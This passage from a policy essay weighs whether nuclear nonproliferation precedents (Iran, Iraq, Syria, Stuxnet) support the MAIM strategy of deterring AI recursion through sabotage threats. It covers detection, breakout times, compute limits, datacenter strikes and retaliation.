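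A state could also start with espionage. Israel identified the Syrian reactor from stolen photographs, without help from inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues think most AI companies are easy to spy on. If they are right, a state without access could base a first threat on stolen information, use that threat to win limited access, and then make a better-informed one. But the first threat would rest on weak evidence. The photographs from Syria showed a reactor vessel, which is hard to explain away, whereas a stolen message showing that agents had worked alone for a week would not establish that people had stopped directing the research.

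Spying could also make the rivalry worse. AI Frontiers notes that an agency monitoring a rival's progress would collect much the same secrets it would need to copy that progress. The rival would have a reason to plant evidence that it was further behind than it was.

### The case for an ambiguous line

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line drawn in advance. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not defined "sufficiently destructive", and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Laws also restrain people even when they use deliberately vague words such as "reasonable".

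They think some lines are too vague to guide anyone, such as a threat to sabotage any project that reaches "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level in every domain). They propose starting with an ambiguous line on recursion and clarifying it through continuing talks between governments. If talks failed, a rival would learn from early, limited sabotage that it had gone too far.

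The power grid is weak evidence, because a state might not attack it for many reasons, including fear of an ordinary military response. Everyone would also know if the grid went down, so the only ambiguity is about how much damage would bring which response, whereas governments might not agree that a recursion had happened at all. Deliberately leaving a threat vague may make a rival more cautious, but leaders gain nothing from being unable to tell whether the rival has done what they warned against.

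Early sabotage has the same difficulty. It might warn off a state that had crossed the line, but if the attacker had mistaken an ordinary training run for a violation, the victim would learn that staying within the line offered no protection.

The nuclear cases don't clearly favour precise lines either. Iran stayed below Netanyahu's number while adding centrifuges. Pakistan also had a numerical limit and broke it. Iran kept enriching to 60% under Biden's vaguer warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a precise line is not essential, but their reply mostly concerns Abecassis's third condition, clear communication. On monitoring, they argue that better transparency could later allow lines to be drawn earlier, with wider safety margins. That plan is reasonable, although it again depends on obtaining the transparency.

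### Three breakout times

Under the warning test, breakout must take longer than detection, decision and action combined. By Heinonen's estimates, detection and a first formal step by the IAEA's board would take about four weeks if Iran cheated openly and at least 15 weeks if it tried to hide. The table applies both estimates to the nuclear and AI cases.

| Case | Breakout time | Left after 4 weeks | Left after 15 weeks |
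|---|---|---|---|
| Iran under the 2015 agreement | 52 weeks | 48 weeks | 37 weeks |
| Iran in June 2025 | 1 week or less | None | None |
| AI recursion lasting a year | 52 weeks | 48 weeks | 37 weeks |
| AI follower cheating two years into a pause (Gan) | 25 weeks | 21 weeks | 10 weeks |
| AI recursion lasting three months | 13 weeks | 9 weeks | None |
| AI recursion lasting two weeks | 2 weeks | None | None |

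A breakout time of one year is comfortably long enough, because it would leave governments eight months or more to argue, impose sanctions or prepare an attack. One week is too short, even though inspectors were visiting Iran's plants that month and might have noticed a change within days.

Estimates of how long an AI recursion would take range from too short for rivals to respond to more than long enough. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months to years, which would give rivals slightly too little time at the low end and more than enough at the high end. Abecassis allows that a recursion could be too fast for rivals to identify and respond to, as it would be if it took two weeks.

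Even the AI rows that pass are optimistic, because they use response times from the nuclear field, which has inspectors, laboratories and an agreed measure. Gan cites an American assessment of how to verify START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment separated collecting information from judging how much a violation mattered. That judgement takes little time for uranium enriched to 90%, but for a laboratory that appears to have automated most of its research, it might take longer than detection.

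According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA plans for a state that has prepared everything for a bomb except the nuclear material. Few states would be so well prepared, but a leading AI developer would be in a comparable position, because its chips, models and software would already be running when it decided to let them work on their own.

A fixed detection standard could also become obsolete. Gan gives the example of a country that starts cheating a year into a pause and catches up in 8.6 months. Inspectors who found the project after ten months would meet a one-year standard and still be too late.

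### Limits on chips and training

Abecassis concludes that states should draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters. *Superintelligence Strategy* already contains part of this idea, since it proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium", though mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states.

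The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how such a limit might work between major powers. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident.

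They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Computing power is the proxy they can measure.

This proxy allows a calculation much like that of nuclear breakout time. FLOP correspond to separative work and chips to centrifuges, so dividing the FLOP required by the chips' combined speed gives a time. The table uses the draft's assumptions about chip speed, with chips doing useful work half the time. The last column shows how long it would take to reach the same capability two years later if better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, the historical trend the draft cites.

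| Hidden chips (H100s) | How hard to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Same capability two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very hard | 2 years | 81 days |
| 100 | Probably hard | 117 days | 13 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 31 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 3 hours |

The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is cautious, so the times in the first time column are less alarming than they look. DeepSeek used three times as much compute to train its V3 model, which is not regarded as a superintelligence. A training run a thousand times above the limit would take about 32 years on 1,000 hidden chips, or about four months on 100,000. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its buildings and power use, so a state would have to build something visible to cheat on a dangerous scale, as it would with a large enrichment plant.

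Chips are also easier to trace at the source than ideas are. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines needed to print them. The IAEA's nuclear monitoring is a precedent for monitoring on this scale. It runs more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has over 23,000 seals in place.

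For measurement and detection, a limit on computing power resembles the enrichment limits much more closely than a line at recursion does. It is most like the cap on centrifuges in the 2015 agreement, but it has three weaknesses that the centrifuge cap did not have to the same degree.

The first appears in the table's last column. Centrifuges improve too, but the 2015 agreement dealt with this by letting Iran enrich only with its oldest type. An algorithm is much harder to confine to a declared building than a centrifuge. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes AI training more efficient. They admit such bans are normally a bad idea, and this one would bring back the problem of monitoring what researchers do.

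Developers may also learn to train without large sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that new methods could spread a frontier-scale run across scattered hardware, and recommends countermeasures. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods says that indirect monitoring of chips is hard to secure against cheating, particularly as algorithms and distributed training improve. More secure chips would help, but by the draft treaty's estimate, good ones would take two to five years to develop.

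The third weakness, which matters most for recursion, is that a training limit does not stop existing models from doing research. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments have to control its use as well as the training of its successors, which would require more invasive inspections. In August 2025 they thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement is now out of date, because by October 2026 OpenAI's agents were finishing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them.

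Governments would also have to accept a line that their companies crossed long ago. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would let people keep using such models but prohibit new ones of that size. Iran gave up most of its centrifuges in 2015 in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States and China are under no comparable pressure, and they would be giving up the leading edge of an industry both are counting on.

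Arms controllers have sometimes restricted only what they could detect. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear explosions because they were hard to detect. A treaty that covered only training would be a similar compromise, since it would leave out research by existing models.

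## Comparing enforcement: strikes, sabotage, retaliation and rebuilding

A government that noticed a rival's recursion in time would still have to stop it, or frighten the rival into stopping. Four of the conditions MIRI lists for deterrence concern the threat itself. The state making the threat needs the means to carry it out and must seem willing to do so. The threatened loss has to outweigh what the rival could gain, and the rival has to weigh losses against gains when it decides what to do.

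In the nuclear cases, governments often had the means to attack but hesitated for other reasons. In 1994, American planners were confident that they could destroy North Korea's plant at Yongbyon, but they feared how North Korea would retaliate. The United States and China would have more to fear from each other, and could be less sure that an attack on an AI project would work.

### What an attack can destroy

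Nuclear programmes and AI projects both depend on some things that an attacker can destroy and others that it can't.

| Target | What an attack can do | What the owner may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor (Iraq, Syria) | Wreck it beyond use | Fuel, scientists and designs |
| Centrifuge plants (Iran) | Destroy the machines at known sites | Spare centrifuges and the skill to make more |
| Buried uranium (Iran) | Block the tunnels | Probably most of the uranium |
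| Datacenter | Destroy chips or cut their power | Other datacenters, and the models |
| Model weights | Destroy the copies an attacker can find | Any other copy, in perfect condition |
| Published methods | Nothing | Everything |

Like Iran's enriched uranium, a model's weights are the product of a long and expensive process and are easy to move. But unlike uranium, weights can be duplicated, so a developer can keep copies in several countries at almost no cost.

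Theft also affects uranium and AI models differently. A raid on the tunnels at Isfahan would take uranium away from Iran, but a rival that stole a model would leave the developer with its copy. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* argues that theft still counts as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. That makes sense if the fear is that one state will dominate the other, but if the fear is losing control of the AI, a second government with the same model increases the risk.

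But weights are useless without chips. Syria's hidden fuel rods were no use after it lost its reactor, and a developer with its weights but no large datacenter would be in the same position unless it could find chips elsewhere. Datacenters are therefore the most promising target, and the dispute is about how many of them an attacker would have to hit.

Mazarr, who co-wrote an early critique of MAIM with two other researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have fewer targets in mind. They point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters that are too large and too hot to hide underground easily. They add that powerful states could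 block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Both estimates may be right, because they are for different tasks. Stopping one project might require attacking one or two sites, but keeping a country from resuming it elsewhere could require attacking most of the country's large datacenters. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer could move its training after losing the first site. Israel had to destroy only one building in Syria, which had no second reactor. The United States, with its many large datacenters, is more like Iran with its spare centrifuges.

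### What Stuxnet achieved

Stuxnet is the best-known precedent for the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. The worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz before security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it.

The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran had installed nearly 9,000, and fewer than half were enriching, so it had others it could use. It replaced the broken machines within months, and its output of low-enriched uranium rose during 2010. Some American officials privately claimed a delay of eighteen months to two years. The output figures show no delay that long, although Iran might have expanded faster without the attack.

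Stuxnet may have delayed Iran more through confusion than through damage, since Iran's engineers did not know why their centrifuges were failing. An AI developer that could not trust its own training runs might also slow down to investigate. But a government that mistakes an attack for bad luck won't learn from it that it has crossed a line. There is no sign that Stuxnet made Iran reconsider enrichment, and within three years Iran had about twice as many centrifuges.

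### Iran's attacks on Amazon's datacenters

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, customers of Amazon's cloud business in the Gulf began reporting failures. Around 60 services went down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon had confirmed that drones hit two of its datacenters in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Jabbour (2026), of the World Economic Forum, describes this as the first time in modern conflict that large commercial datacenters became explicit targets of physical attack.

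The disruption lasted far longer than the attacks. Amazon divides each cloud region into several "availability zones", separate groups of datacenters, so that one can fail without stopping the rest. In April the company lost a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. At the end of that month it still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected recovery to take several more months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

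On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*).

Drones can put a large datacenter out of action for months, even in countries with modern air defences. The strikes on AWS datacenters did much less to stop the work those datacenters had been doing. By September most customers had moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. A frontier AI project would be harder to move than a company's website, because it needs a very large number of chips in one place and there is little spare capacity. But its developers would also have backups, and a company the size of Amazon can replace its buildings.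 Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Iran was not trying to enforce a limit on AI research. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, thinks the Guards also wanted to create doubt about the UAE's plans for AI infrastructure, but failed. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* likewise found that building was continuing. There are some signs of doubt, though. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, as of September OpenAI had not signed a lease for its share of a giant campus in Abu Dhabi, more than a year after announcing the project, although the war may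 not be the reason.

### Retaliation between nuclear powers

The attacks on Amazon are better evidence about retaliation than about enforcement. Iran had no nuclear weapons and was under heavy bombardment, but it could still reach American datacenters. In April it threatened OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, as Tarre (2026) reported in *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus*. An AI power that sabotages a rival would expose its own AI industry to similar attacks.

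Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM's biggest weakness is that a rival could deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a datacenter would be even more provocative. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

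The nuclear record strongly supports this objection in the case of open attacks. No nuclear power is known to have bombed another's nuclear programme. The Soviet Union considered it in 1969, five years after China's first test, and asked American contacts how Washington would react, but did not attack. The United States had already decided against striking China in 1964, before China had a bomb.

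Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks even when the stakes are low, and they do not expect states to begin with missiles. The historical record supports them better on this point, because Stuxnet did not start a war. But Iran was a much weaker state, and it may still have retaliated. Cyberattacks disrupted the websites of American banks between 2011 and 2013, and many analysts interpreted them as retaliation. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over the attacks.

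Delaney has tried to put numbers on the whole sequence. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* Delaney takes the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur, and estimates three probabilities:

1. China comes to expect that American superintelligence would leave it nearly powerless (70%).
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60%).
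3. If both happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplied together, these give about 25%, which Delaney calls the chance that the dynamic slows AI by at least six months. But he defines the second step to include a six-month delay, so the chance of that delay is 42%, the probability of the first two steps together. The 25% is the chance that sabotage works and the United States then backs down. The other 17% covers cases where China delays American AI and the United States refuses to back down, which is where a wider war seems most likely.

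These are one analyst's judgements, and we can't derive better ones from the nuclear cases. Those cases suggest, however, that the third step is the hardest to predict. Syria did not retaliate when it was attacked and Iran fired missiles at an American base, but neither could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to slow down if China offered to limit its own AI development. If China kept racing while sabotaging American projects, the attacks would look like an attempt to win.

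### The right to enforce a line

Iraq, Syria and Iran had promised in the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, and had accepted inspection. An attacker could therefore at least claim to be enforcing an obligation the other state had broken. No AI treaty contains a comparable promise, so a government running a recursion would break no international commitment, and no agency would have the authority to rule that it had.

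The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not give states a right to bomb violators. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and the Council authorised none of the strikes on reactors or enrichment plants. It unanimously condemned Israel in 1981 for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance a day before Israel attacked, but that finding was grounds for reporting Iran to the Council, not for using force.

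Wildeford and Delaney expect governments to regard attacks on datacenters as illegitimate because training AI is a normal and lawful activity. In their RAND critique, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits pursuing total dominance better than trying to prevent it. They add that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

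Attitudes to preventive strikes may have shifted since 1981, when the Security Council condemned the attacker. In September 2026, after two rounds of attacks on Iran, the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran. But the United States had joined the attacks and could veto any resolution against them, and Iran had failed for years to answer the inspectors' questions. The board could hold those failures against Iran because Iran had accepted inspection. Unless a treaty came first, the norm that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for would have to develop without such a record.

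A mutual ban on recursion would be fairer than the NPT in one respect. Israel and the United States kept their own nuclear weapons while attacking the programmes of states that had none. Under MAIM, a government that threatened to sabotage a rival's recursion would expect the same response to its own. But it could claim to be fairer only if its own companies refrained from recursion, and several leading ones intend to automate their research.

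Location adds a further difficulty. The three states that lost reactors or enrichment plants owned them and had built them on their own territory. But an American AI project may run partly in Abu Dhabi, in a building that also serves local businesses, so a rival that attacked it would also be attacking the UAE.

### Whether being stopped is worse than stopping

The best-known objection in the RAND critique is that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that the losses are "essentially the same", so a determined government might as well go ahead with the project.

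In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who oppose racing, set out how advocates of an AI race see the choice facing two rivals. Each state gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it alone holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the order of the numbers matters, but the numbers can still illustrate how much a threat of sabotage has to achieve. Suppose one state holds back but sabotages the other if it races. The other state gets 4 if it races and escapes sabotage, and 3 if it holds back. The threat therefore deters it only if sabotage is likely enough to succeed that racing is worth less than 3 on average.

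| What the racer gets if sabotage stops it | Chance of being stopped needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 3, the same as holding back | No chance is high enough |
| 2, the same as an open race | More than 50% |
| 1 | More than 33% |
| 0, the same as being left behind | More than 25% |

The first row illustrates the RAND objection that if a failed attempt carries no extra penalty, racing is at least as good as restraint, however likely sabotage is. The results in the other rows also depend on how much winning is worth. If it were worth 40 instead of 4, even the harshest penalty in the table would deter only a state that thought it had more than a 92% chance of being stopped. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a strategic monopoly might well value winning that highly.

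Iran, however, lost less under the 2015 agreement than it did after the 2025 strikes. The agreement let it keep 5,060 working centrifuges and gave it relief from sanctions. After the strikes it had no known working enrichment plant, and the sanctions returned. Similarly, an AI developer that stopped short of recursion could keep its datacenters, customers and human-directed research. A developer that lost its main datacenter to an attack would also lose the income from it.

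The difficulty for MAIM is that larger penalties require more dangerous attacks. Covert sabotage that spoils a training run leaves the buildings and the business intact, so it comes close to the RAND case, in which trying brings little extra loss. Destroying the datacenter would do much more harm but would also be much more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can be useful even if threatening it does not deter a state determined to build superintelligence. Rivals might still push that state towards a slower and safer method by tying the threat to an especially risky one, such as recursion. The state would also have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise have spent on research.

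Iran responded to Netanyahu's red line by limiting one stockpile while adding centrifuges. This is a modest precedent for using threats to steer a rival. Threats can change a government's path, but the government chooses the new one, which may be harder to monitor.

### Hiding, hardening and hurrying

After the strike on Osirak, Iraq moved to secret enrichment. A threatened AI developer might similarly spread its work over smaller sites or move it to a classified government facility. Datacenters large enough for AI recursion are difficult to hide for now, so dispersing or moving the work would probably slow the developer down, which is part of what a saboteur wants. Rivals would also know less about the project.

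Hardening is easier to buy in small amounts. The Washington Post cites an estimate that walls and protection for the servers add about 5 to 7% to the cost of a datacenter, though the figure comes from a company that sells blast-proof panels. Building underground takes longer. Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* cites an estimate of more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. This is a much smaller increase in construction time than the three to five times in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but the cheapest project Semafor's source had priced was a $45 million bunker, which is tiny by frontier AI standards.

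Critics and supporters of MAIM disagree about whether states should harden their AI infrastructure. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its own, and to promise formally not to attack China's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavy hardening would look like a drastic escalation. They think a state that insisted on it despite warnings and limited sabotage would give its rivals "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

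The nuclear record gives little support to inferring a state's intentions from how heavily it protects a site. Barak treated Fordow's depth as a sign that Iran was waiting until it was immune from attack before building a bomb, but a government that fears an air raid would bury its plant whatever it planned to do inside. Iraq learned to disguise and protect its buildings after Israel bombed it. Hardening shows that a government takes the threat seriously, and a state with a purely commercial datacenter might do the same after what happened to Amazon.

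Mazarr's comparison with the Cold War is also incomplete. He argues that MAIM "inverts" the logic of mutual assured destruction, which kept the peace because neither side could win by striking first. Protecting missiles helped because it made retaliation certain. Protecting a datacenter would instead preserve a project that the other side fears, so it might encourage an attack during construction, much as Israel hurried its planning in 2012 because Fordow was nearing completion.

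A pledge not to attack has a nuclear precedent. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to strike each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, through several crises. The agreement reduces one cause of war, but it has not slowed either country's weapons programme. Mazarr can accept a pledge that doesn't slow AI development because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no moment when one state could disarm the rest. But if an AI recursion might escape human control, the pledge would protect a project that other states might need to stop.

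A state under threat may also decide to hurry. Mazarr points out that whoever reached superintelligence before an attack could then prevent it, so the threat gives both sides a reason to move faster. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel, and within days it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60% for the first time. It may have been planning that step anyway to put pressure on the nuclear talks then under way, but the sabotage did not make it more cautious.

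### Graduated sabotage and pressure for inspection

Mazarr and his colleagues warned that two states watching each other for the critical moment in AI development would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this could happen but blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would frighten governments with or without MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who have no stake in MAIM, also think that belief in a decisive AI advantage gives states a motive for preventive war. Israel's planning against Iran supports Hendrycks and Khoja on this point, since Israel feared an Iranian bomb without any shared doctrine.

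MAIM is meant to reduce the danger mainly through gradual escalation. A state would begin with limited sabotage to show its discomfort, giving its rival time to negotiate before anything worse happened. Delaney adds that a series of small steps might convince the United States that China was not bluffing.

Israel escalated against Iraq in steps, from pressure on France to an explosion at the warehouse that held the reactor core. Iraq did not stop, and Israel eventually bombed the reactor. Iran kept enriching through a decade and a half of sabotage, killings of scientists and sanctions, and scaled back only under negotiated agreements. In both countries, the steps short of bombing delayed the programme without ending it. Some were also secret, and a government can't respond to a warning it doesn't recognise as one. Sabotage can deter without the victim knowing who did it, as Hendrycks and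 Khoja argue, but the victim must know it was sabotage.

Finally, they reply that the threat of sabotage can push states towards verification. They argue that few governments would voluntarily stop developing AI without a way to detect and prevent violations, and that a government that knows its projects are vulnerable has a reason to let others see that those projects are harmless. The nuclear cases support a version of this, since North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015 both accepted limits and inspection under pressure, though each also got something valuable in return.

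Countries have tended to resist inspection after a threat against them is carried out. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within days of the strikes in June 2025, and in November 2026 it was still barring inspectors from the bombed plants. Syria cleared its site and stalled for years. Iraq let inspectors search its secret facilities only after it lost a war in 1991, a defeat that no government could plan to inflict on the United States or China.
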